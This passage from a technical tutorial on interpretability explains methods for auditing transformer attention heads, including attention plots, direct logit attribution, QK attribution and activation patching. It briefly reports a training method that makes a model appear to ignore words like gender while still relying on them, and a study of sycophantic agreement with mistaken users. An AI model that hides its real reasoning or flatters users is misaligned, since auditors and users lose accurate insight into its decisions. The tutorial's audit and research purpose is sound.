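Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention at all. When they made all the attention weights equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) for telling hockey posts from baseball posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so it's unsurprising that changing the weights makes little difference in such a model. They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting points. For records of patients without diabetes, the attention weights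 varied so much between these models that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

In their last two experiments, they first trained complete models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals while attending as differently as possible. They then used the resulting attention weights, and several other sets, as fixed weights in a small network that processes each word without its neighbours. If attention weights are arbitrary, the small network's performance shouldn't depend on which set it uses.

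| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the small network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contained information about which words matter. The weights from the models trained to attend differently helped much less on three of the four datasets. On the anaemia records they helped just as much, so the original pattern was no better supported as the explanation there.

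Both sides were therefore partly right. Attention weights indicate which words tend to matter, but they don't reliably explain a particular decision. They can also be manipulated. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which reviews the dispute, describes a training method that lowers a model's attention to chosen words while the model continues to rely on them. Someone could use this method to make a model appear to ignore a person's gender when it doesn't.

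The same review notes that the dispute mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism. A transformer has many heads in many layers, so the percentages above don't carry over. Mixing is still a problem, though. In GPT-2 small, for example, the second "John" held information about the position of the first. Kadem and Zheng conclude from this history that attention plots are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening.

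### Attention sinks and norm-weighted attention

In transformers, much of the attention goes to tokens with little content. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that heads in early layers attend more to the marker at the start of the input, those in middle layers to the marker that separates passages, and those in the final layers to full stops and commas. From the fifth layer on, the separator receives more attention but matters less to the prediction.

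An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but contributes little to the output. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is often the first token, the only one that every position can attend to. When no token is relevant to a head, the head can put its attention weight on the sink with little effect on the output, if the vector it carries from that token is short.

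Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring that length. In the notation used earlier for a head's output, they replace the weight $A_{ij}$ with the length, or norm, of the whole term:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and a noun a weight of 0.10. If the first token's vector has length 0.1 and the noun's has length 3, the norm-weighted values are 0.09 and 0.30. The noun gets a ninth as much attention as the first token but contributes more than three times as much.

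Using this measure, Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's heads take little from the special markers. Earlier studies had concluded the opposite from the attention weights alone. Kobayashi and colleagues also used the norms in a translation model to match words between the two languages, and the matches were reasonable.

An auditor can compute norms almost as easily as attention weights, and should probably plot both by default. But a norm measures only the size of the vector a head moves from a position, not its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

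A head that attends mostly to a sink can still affect the model's output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in Pythia, a family of small open models. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The researchers identified the connections between components that perform this task, then removed those belonging to heads that attend mainly to the first token. Accuracy fell from 90% to 22% in the model with 160 million parameters, and from 96% to 77% in the one with 410 million. Removing the same number of random connections reduced accuracy to 1% and 3%, so the sink heads mattered less than most. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that these heads suppress competing signals.

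### From a plot to a tested hypothesis

To describe where a head attends, an auditor should start with a large sample of ordinary text as well as the prompts for the task under study, because a head with several behaviours may show only one on the task prompts. The auditor then scores the patterns, for example by how much attention each head gives to the previous token or to the first one, and looks closely at heads with extreme scores. Finally, the auditor writes a hypothesis that predicts where the head will attend on new text, and composes inputs on which that prediction could fail.

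Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for this kind of work in *HeadVis* and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. One of their scores picks out induction heads, which attend from a repeated token to whatever followed it earlier and copy that forward. The score is a head's average attention between those pairs of tokens.

One head at first looked like an ordinary induction head, but its strongest attention in one text went from the end of the word "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream". QK attribution, which divides a matching score among learned features, showed that the head was matching the "ee" sound at the ends of lines. It used this rhyme to find the place in the earlier line, then copied the line break as any induction head would.

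Ordinary text can also reveal previously unnoticed behaviours in a known head. Earlier research had described an early-layer head that helps Haiku keep track of line width by attending from each line break to a previous one. Luger and colleagues found that this head also attends between the parts of years and long words. Haiku splits years such as 1776 into two tokens, "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In long words such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

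These could still have been one behaviour inside the head, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most, and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. A stricter check would be to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original.

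A simple, correct description can still be incomplete. In the examples, the head appeared to respond to all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried successive years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention plots nor the attributions had indicated this cutoff.

A head can also turn out to be more general than its task suggested. Earlier research had identified one that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were questions of this kind. It seemed to attend to whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, and its vectors formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think this head probably has a single behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

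### A head that attends to the odd one out

*HeadVis* describes a middle-layer head that attends mostly between places and people. Attention plots from ordinary text didn't make clear how the places and people were related. In one text about basketball, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player.

The researchers guessed that the head was attending to things that *don't* belong together. In sentences they wrote to test this, "Madrid" attended more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. If the head had no preference, this would happen about 20% of the time.

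Luger and colleagues found the same result in the head's weights. They compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities and 0.01 for a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the query and key weights act, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. They call this "same-set suppression".

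One example still made no sense. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the position of "a" contained features that represent Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity, Chikumbuso, and written those features there. So the later head was responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, which a reader couldn't have guessed from the word "a".

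To test this explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. They also tried the 51 other African countries, and the median attention was 0.27.

Most of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 would also have occurred with a typical country unrelated to Zambia. The better comparison is between 0.27 and 0.08, which still supports the explanation but leaves the unusually high value for Ivory Coast unexplained. An auditor who tried only the Zambia swap would have overestimated the effect. Swapping a word can also change the scores of every other token, and since the weights must sum to one, attention to a token can fall just because another token has become a better match.

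Luger and colleagues think same-set suppression is only part of what this head does. Some of the head's examples in ordinary text aren't about places, and others show attention between places in the same region with no odd one out.

The researchers changed the text and measured what happened to the attention, so these experiments give causal evidence about how the input affects attention, but not about the head's downstream effects. The name "same-set suppression" refers to weak attention between members of a set, though it is easy to misread as a claim that the head lowers the score of some answer.

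### How stable labels from attention patterns are

Nobody can examine hundreds of heads this closely, so large studies label them automatically. Bayat Makou and colleagues labeled 1,088 heads in five Pythia models, using the average attention from the position where the model makes its prediction. A head could count as a sink head if it gave more than 0.30 of its attention to the first token, as a previous-token head if it gave more than 0.20 to the preceding token, and as an induction head if it gave more than 0.15 to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Normally one score also had to stand out from the rest. Heads that met no criterion were labeled "diffuse". Sink heads made up 35% to 67% of heads, depending on the model.

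The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and halving or doubling them changed 7% to 35% of the labels. For example, a hypothetical head that gives 0.40 of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest thinly would be labelled a sink head at a threshold of 0.30 but diffuse at 0.60. With the thresholds fixed, 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label when the copying task was repeated with a new sample of words.

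The number of heads found also depends on which token is scored. Induction heads are usually described as attending to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, but this rule scored attention to the earlier occurrence itself. Only 2% to 6% of heads in each model passed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored attention to the following token instead, they found 100 induction heads, about 9% of the total. Neither rule measures whether the head copies anything. They computed a separate copying score from the value and output weights but didn't use it to assign labels.

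Results about groups of heads were more stable than the labels of individual heads. In all five models, and at every threshold the researchers tried, sink heads were rarer among the heads that the copying task used for both common and uncommon words. These labels can therefore support claims about proportions. For a claim about a single head, an auditor should report the score, the texts behind it and the threshold, so that readers can see whether the head was borderline.

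### Replacing attention patterns with programs

The strongest recent evidence for attention patterns comes from Hayes, Li and Andreas's *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B cost about $150.

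To compare a program's pattern $\hat{A}$ with the real pattern $A$, they used a measure of overlap:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the program predicts 0.6 to 0.4, the overlap is $(0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4)$, or 67%. For each head, the researchers chose the best program from the whole collection, usually one written for a different head. The average overlap was 79% in Llama-3B. The paper reports two averages for GPT-2, 69% and 61%.

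Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' attention patterns with programs, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type increased it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. This is good causal evidence that attention patterns matter and that many of them follow rules a person can read.

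This result isn't evidence that the programs explain what the heads do. The experiment replaced only the matrix $A$, so each head's own value and output weights still determined what it wrote. A program that fits a head would fit it just as well if the head's output weights were reversed or set to zero.

The order of replacement also made the early results look better than they were. A program that always attends to the first token is easy to write and fits a sink head very well, so the model could probably do without many of the first heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues tested this by deleting the same heads instead. In TinyLlama, deletion raised perplexity no more than the programs did until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On multiple-choice reasoning tests, deletion and the programs gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama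 had been replaced. But in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion on perplexity at every level tested.

Replacing 30% to 40% of heads with programs did not significantly reduce scores on the reasoning tests. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture the functional role of those heads, which is too strong, since an empty program would have passed the same test for many of them. The results support a narrower but still useful claim that, for heads where programs clearly do better than deletion, a readable rule about where to attend is enough for the model's own weights to perform most of the rest of the head's function.

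### Learning which heads' attention to trust

If some heads' attention predicts what matters and other heads' attention doesn't, a researcher can try to learn which is which. Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues took this approach in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). They treat the attention that each head pays to a part of the prompt as a separate measurement. They then ablate parts of the prompt, record how the model's output changes, and fit a coefficient $w_h$ for each head $h$ so that a weighted sum of the attention predicts the change:

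$$\text{predicted effect of token } j = \sum_h w_h\, A^{(h)}_{j}$$

Here $A^{(h)}_{j}$ is the attention from head $h$ to token $j$ while the model writes its answer. A head that always attends to the first token, whatever the answer depends on, should receive a coefficient near zero. Once the coefficients are fixed, the attention weights are enough to estimate which parts of a new prompt mattered, without further ablations.

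This answers the main complaint from 2019 in a practical way, because the researchers measure how well attention indicates importance for each head instead of assuming that it does. The coefficients still depend on the prompts used to fit them, so an auditor working with a different kind of text should check some of the predictions against new ablations. A large coefficient also doesn't show that a head causes the effect its attention predicts. If two heads attend to the same tokens but only one influences the answer, the attention of either will predict the result equally well.

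## Measuring what a head writes to the output

In direct logit attribution, an auditor passes a head's output alone through the model's last step to calculate how much it adds to the score of each possible answer. The calculation takes little compute and, unlike an attention plot, shows whether the head raised or lowered an answer's score.

### Direct logit attribution step by step

Take the sentence that GPT-2 small completes with "Mary" rather than "John". To find a head's direct contribution to that choice, an auditor would:

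1. run the model and record the vector the head adds at the last position, along with the scale $\sigma$ by which the model divides the residual stream just before the unembedding
2. divide the head's vector by the same $\sigma$
3. take the dot product of the result with $u_M - u_J$, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John"
4. split this number among the source tokens.

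In symbols, for a head at position $i$:

$$\frac{(u_M - u_J)\cdot \text{output}_i}{\sigma} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{(u_M - u_J)\cdot W_O W_V x_j}{\sigma}$$

In GPT-2, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. The normalisation step also subtracts their mean and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Both operations are linear, so the auditor can fold them into the unembedding vectors. The earlier example with a name, a verb and a comma used the same calculation for a single logit, without dividing by $\sigma$.

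The difference between two answers' logits is usually more informative than one logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's on average. That gap makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other, and a head that adds 1 to the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

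The contribution measures only the difference between the two chosen answers. A contribution of +1 could mean that the head raised "Mary" or lowered "John", so an auditor who wants to report which one happened should also compare each name with the average token. A head that raises both names equally scores zero, even if it is the reason the model predicts a name at all.

### What the calculation leaves out

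Direct logit attribution assigns a small effect to a head that affects the output through later components, such as the GPT-2 small heads that change where the copying heads attend.

Holding $\sigma$ fixed introduces an error even in the direct effect. Suppose the final residual stream has two coordinates. The first is the answer's score before normalization, which is 3, and the second is 4 and affects no answer. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives the answer a score of 0.6. If a single head wrote all of the second coordinate, its direct logit attribution is zero, because it wrote nothing in the answer's direction. But without that head, the length would be 3 and the score would be 1, so the head lowers the score by 0.4.

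Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect for every head in GPT-2 small. They calculated the exact effect by subtracting the head's vector from the final stream, normalising again and taking the change in the logit. The two differed by 49% of the average size of the exact effect. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the difference was zero. They measured the logit of the actual next token, so the error may be different for the gap between two answers' logits. The exact calculation needs only one extra normalisation per head, so an auditor who plans to report a number for a particular head should probably use it.

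The method is least reliable for early layers. Applying the unembedding to an early head's output assumes the output will still be in the stream at the end, but later components may have removed it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a small four-layer model. The output of one first-layer head stayed in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads removed about 91% of it by writing roughly its negative. When the researchers hid the early head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, 91% of it remained after that layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

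Direct logit attribution assigns the early head a large contribution and the erasing heads a large opposite one. For example, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and according to this method, the early head raises the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's apparent contribution stayed about the same when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text, so it can't explain why the model predicts "bottom" here. They recommend trying prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution averages out, and checking the result with activation patching.

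### A head that lowers the names it attends to

Direct logit attribution can be very informative for a head in a late layer, because little comes after it to alter its output. The best-studied case is L10H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), one of two heads that Wang and colleagues found attend to names and lower those names' logits. When they reversed the sign of the value and output weights and repeated their copying test, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time for these two heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

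*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head L10H7 responds to predictions made by earlier components. When they predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 detects the prediction, attends back to the word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers favour a second "love", and L10H7 suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. L10H7's attention plot shows it attending to "Mary" just before the model predicts "Mary", so a reader could easily credit the head with a prediction that it made less likely.

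The researchers separately checked what the head writes and when it attends. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On ordinary web text, the figure was 78.2% for pairs of tokens where the head's attention weight was above 10%.

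To study the head's attention, the researchers gave it a query containing only the prediction of one token and measured which token's key matched it best. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both reading tokens and predicting them, so the head might have been matching repeated words. When the researchers replaced the prediction with the representation of a token that the model had just read, the match was much weaker. This suggests that the head responds to the model's prediction of the next token.

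The head suppresses likely words, which improves GPT-2 small's predictions on average, although it made predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it made them better. Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

These results might describe only a minor part of what L10H7 does. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything except copy suppression from the head's direct effect and measured how much of the effect remained. They kept the head's output from the 5% of source tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with an average. They then reduced each vector they had kept to the part that lowered the logit of its own source token.

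They compared the resulting predictions with the original model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{divergence with the head's direct effect removed}}$$

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the source tokens gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part comes from simplifying the output. One reason is that the head also suppresses related words. When it attends to "prisons", for example, it may suppress "prison" even more than "prisons".

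The 76.9% figure depends on the measure and needs to be compared with other heads' scores. Copy suppression explained only 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error). L10H7 scored highest on the KL measure, but many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% under the same kinds of restriction, so a head that isn't a copy suppressor can still score fairly high.

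The test also keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it leaves in place. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the model's prediction of each source token, which explained 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The results therefore strongly support the claim that L10H7 lowers the output scores of the words it attends to, but they only partly explain how strongly it will attend to them in a given text.

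L10H7 also shows why an auditor should keep the sign of each head's effect when ranking heads. A search for heads that help produce the right answer will miss L10H7, and a ranking by absolute size will list it alongside the copying heads, even though they do a different job.

### Explaining why a head attended

Direct logit attribution takes the attention pattern as given. It can show that a head added to the logit for "Mary" because it moved information from the "Mary" token, but not why the head attended to that token instead of "John".

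Attribution graphs, a more detailed method that Anthropic developed, originally had the same gap. The nodes are learned features, which are directions in activation space that a trained dictionary finds and that should each stand for one concept. An edge shows how much one feature contributes to another. To make these contributions linear, the method runs the model and treats the resulting attention patterns as constants. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a calculation that includes the value and output weights but not the query and key weights.

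Kamath and colleagues give an example where this leaves out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, which shows only that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it. Their solution, QK attribution, explains the attention score, the matching score before the softmax.

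The method first writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. At the query position, which is doing the attending, feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $f_i$. At the key position, feature $j$ has activation $c_j$ and direction $f_j$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$, the score is then

$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j \left(f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

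Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features. Suppose a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the head's weights give the pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. The error terms cover the part of the stream that the dictionary does not reconstruct.

For "Sally", the important pairs included features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers chose the heads that carried most of the information between the two positions, and removed those features from the input those heads use at "Sally" to compute their attention. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

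To choose those heads, they needed to know how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph. They call these amounts head loadings. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s\right) A^{(h)}_{p_t p_s}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and each term in the sum is the loading of one head $h$. The method is close to direct logit attribution, but its target is a later feature instead of an answer's logit. An auditor can use head loadings to find the heads that matter for an edge and QK attribution to explain why those heads attended.

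The formula works only if no more than one layer of attention separates the features. If ten layers with 12 heads each separate them, information can pass through any one head or none at each layer, which gives $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention.

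Even then, many heads can contribute to the same edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used a related calculation on GPT-2 with the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Accounting for 80% of the link from "large" to the prediction "small" took more than 40 heads. After further training that penalised attention between tokens, five heads were enough, with almost no loss in the quality of the model's predictions. The retrained model is much easier to explain, but its explanation may not apply to the original.

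### How the model picks an answer to a multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B", and the original graph showed little more than an edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer.

Head loadings attributed this edge to a fairly small set of heads. In these heads, a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B raised the attention score by interacting both with query-side features indicating that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question and with a constant bias term. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model has to choose one.

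The researchers tested this by changing what the heads read when deciding where to attend. They weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it to option A or C. The effects on the model's answer supported their account, but the researchers could not fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms obscured the earlier steps.

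### Concordance and discordance heads

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it does this by recalling the colour of a banana and comparing it with the colour in the question.

The model's answer "Yes" traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to one for discordant statements. Both received strong input from features at "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the model's opposite answers. However, different heads clearly carried the information in each case. Concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong.

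QK attribution explained the difference. The pairing of "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. Once a head attends to "banana", its value and output weights turn the information there into a "plausible property" or a "discordant statement". The model's judgement therefore depends on which heads attend, which a method with frozen attention takes as given.

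To test this, the researchers used the question about a yellow banana and changed only the query-side input to these heads, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern or an attribution alone, because the intervention changed both where the heads attended and the answer.

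In other interventions, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, though this doesn't show that one head normally decides it. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that the model may need several checks to succeed before it accepts a statement, but only one to fail before it rejects it.

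The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Again, the model showed no clear sign of first working out the sum. At "23", it had features for numbers separated by intervals of 5, and these matched the "5" in the correct equation.

In other cases, heads attend to similar positions but move different information from them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user. In a small Gemma model, the most important heads attended mostly to punctuation and other structural tokens, at much the same positions whether the user's opinion was right or wrong. The paper concludes that the value vectors at those positions already contained the information about correctness. Explaining the attention scores would reveal little about this behaviour, so an auditor should first check whether attention differs between the two conditions.

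### Limits of QK attribution

QK attribution explains one score at a time, so it doesn't show how tokens compete for a head's attention. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.79. If the other two scores rise to 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.33, even though its score and that score's attribution are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues could calculate attributions for the competing tokens, but had no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

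Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with competition directly. They divide the input to a head among the earlier components that wrote it, and estimate how much each part raises the final attention weight, after the softmax. They then remove the parts with the largest effects, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold. This method doesn't need a trained dictionary, so it avoids that source of reconstruction error. It also handles rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order that complicates the simple formula above by making the matching score depend on the distance between tokens. The parts it finds are unlabeled, so the researchers had a language model describe them. The descriptions passed their test of fit for 63% of the parts in GPT-2 small and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

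Reconstruction error matters because a list of readable feature pairs can look complete even when the dictionary has missed much of the attention score. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) report how much of the score is left unexplained. For prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", they split attention scores into a part for the object's identity, a part for its place in the list and an unexplained remainder. Swapping the first two parts between boxes moved most of the attention to the new box, but not all of it. Researchers using this method must decide in advance which properties to look for.

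An explanation from one prompt may not apply to another. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role in the prompt under study and don't expect them to have only that role elsewhere. Franco and colleagues found that when GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, even the order of the names affects which information reaches the heads and how the model identifies the right name. An auditor who has explained one such sentence should therefore repeat the analysis with the names in the other order before describing how the model handles these sentences in general.

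Claude's internals are not public, but auditors can try a similar analysis on an open model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that lists the pairs of query and key features contributing most to attention between two positions. The tool builds on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

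## Testing a head's effect by intervention

Direct logit attribution and QK attribution describe a run of the model that has already happened. To find out what would have happened without a head, an auditor has to change the running model and compare the results. A full test has six steps:

1. choose the behaviour and a metric for it
2. write pairs of prompts that differ only in the respect under study
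3. screen all the heads with attribution patching, a fast approximation
4. confirm the strongest candidates by ablation or activation patching
5. trace which later components use each head's output
6. compare the effect with that of random sets of equally many heads.

Each step involves choices that can change the result, so an auditor should state them along with the finding.

### Choosing a metric

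For the sentence that GPT-2 small completes with "Mary", the usual metric is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most because heads add to logits. A head that always adds 1 to the difference scores 1 regardless of the other heads. Its effect on a token's probability depends on the starting probability. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but raises 15% to about 57%.

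Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the model favoured "John", then restored the original output of one head at a time. After the change, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads known to suppress names lowered it by 0.022, which was too close to the ordinary spread across heads to be flagged. When Zhang and Nanda used the logit difference instead, they found both heads.

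An auditor should also check the two logits separately, as in direct logit attribution. The altered prompt makes the model favour "John", so a patch that only damages the model may lower the logit for "John" and look like a partial return to "Mary". Accuracy is better for a final check than for a search for heads that matter, because a head can contribute substantially without changing the model's top answer on its own.

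### Writing matched prompts

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. The result applies only to the difference between the two. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation finds components that handle the language. A head that responds to the clean and corrupted prompts in the same way will show no effect, even if the model can't answer without it.

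Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another suitable word and found that the noise disrupted the mechanism they wanted to study. In normal sentences, the copying heads in GPT-2 small placed 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After a swap, they attended similarly to the new correct name, but after noise, their attention was split between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the heads that steer the copying heads recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped prompts, but only about half of it in the noisy ones.

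The result also depends on which word the auditor swaps. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found only one of the three copying heads using the logit difference. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of corruption before concluding that a head has no effect. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

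### Restoring or corrupting

An auditor can copy a clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns, or copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks. These can give opposite answers about the same head. Suppose the output depends on two heads, A and B:

| How the output depends on the heads | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
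|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| It needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Restoring a head's output shows whether the head is enough to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting the output shows whether the behaviour depends on it. An auditor who doesn't know how the heads combine should run both tests.

Restoring a late component can also make it appear responsible for computation done earlier in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the pair. Restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the result of the head's computation. The early head seems irrelevant when the auditor restores it alone, but corrupting it stops the model from producing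 "Prize".

### Screening with attribution patching

Exact patching takes one run per head, so a sweep over a thousand heads and a hundred prompt pairs takes 100,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. *Conversations* (2025) sets out the calculation for restoring clean activations in the corrupted run:

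$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the head's output, $m$ is the metric, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in $a$ and can be far off otherwise.

The screen can miss a head that changes where a later head attends. In an invented example, the later head divides its attention between two tokens, and restoring the earlier head moves the right token's attention score from 4 below the other token's to 4 above it. The right token's attention weight rises from 0.02 to 0.98. The screen estimates this change from the slope of the softmax at the starting point, which is only 0.018, so its estimate is $8 \times 0.018 = 0.14$, about a seventh of the true change. An auditor should therefore set a low threshold for the screen and patch a sample of the rejected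 heads exactly.

### Zero, mean or resampled ablation

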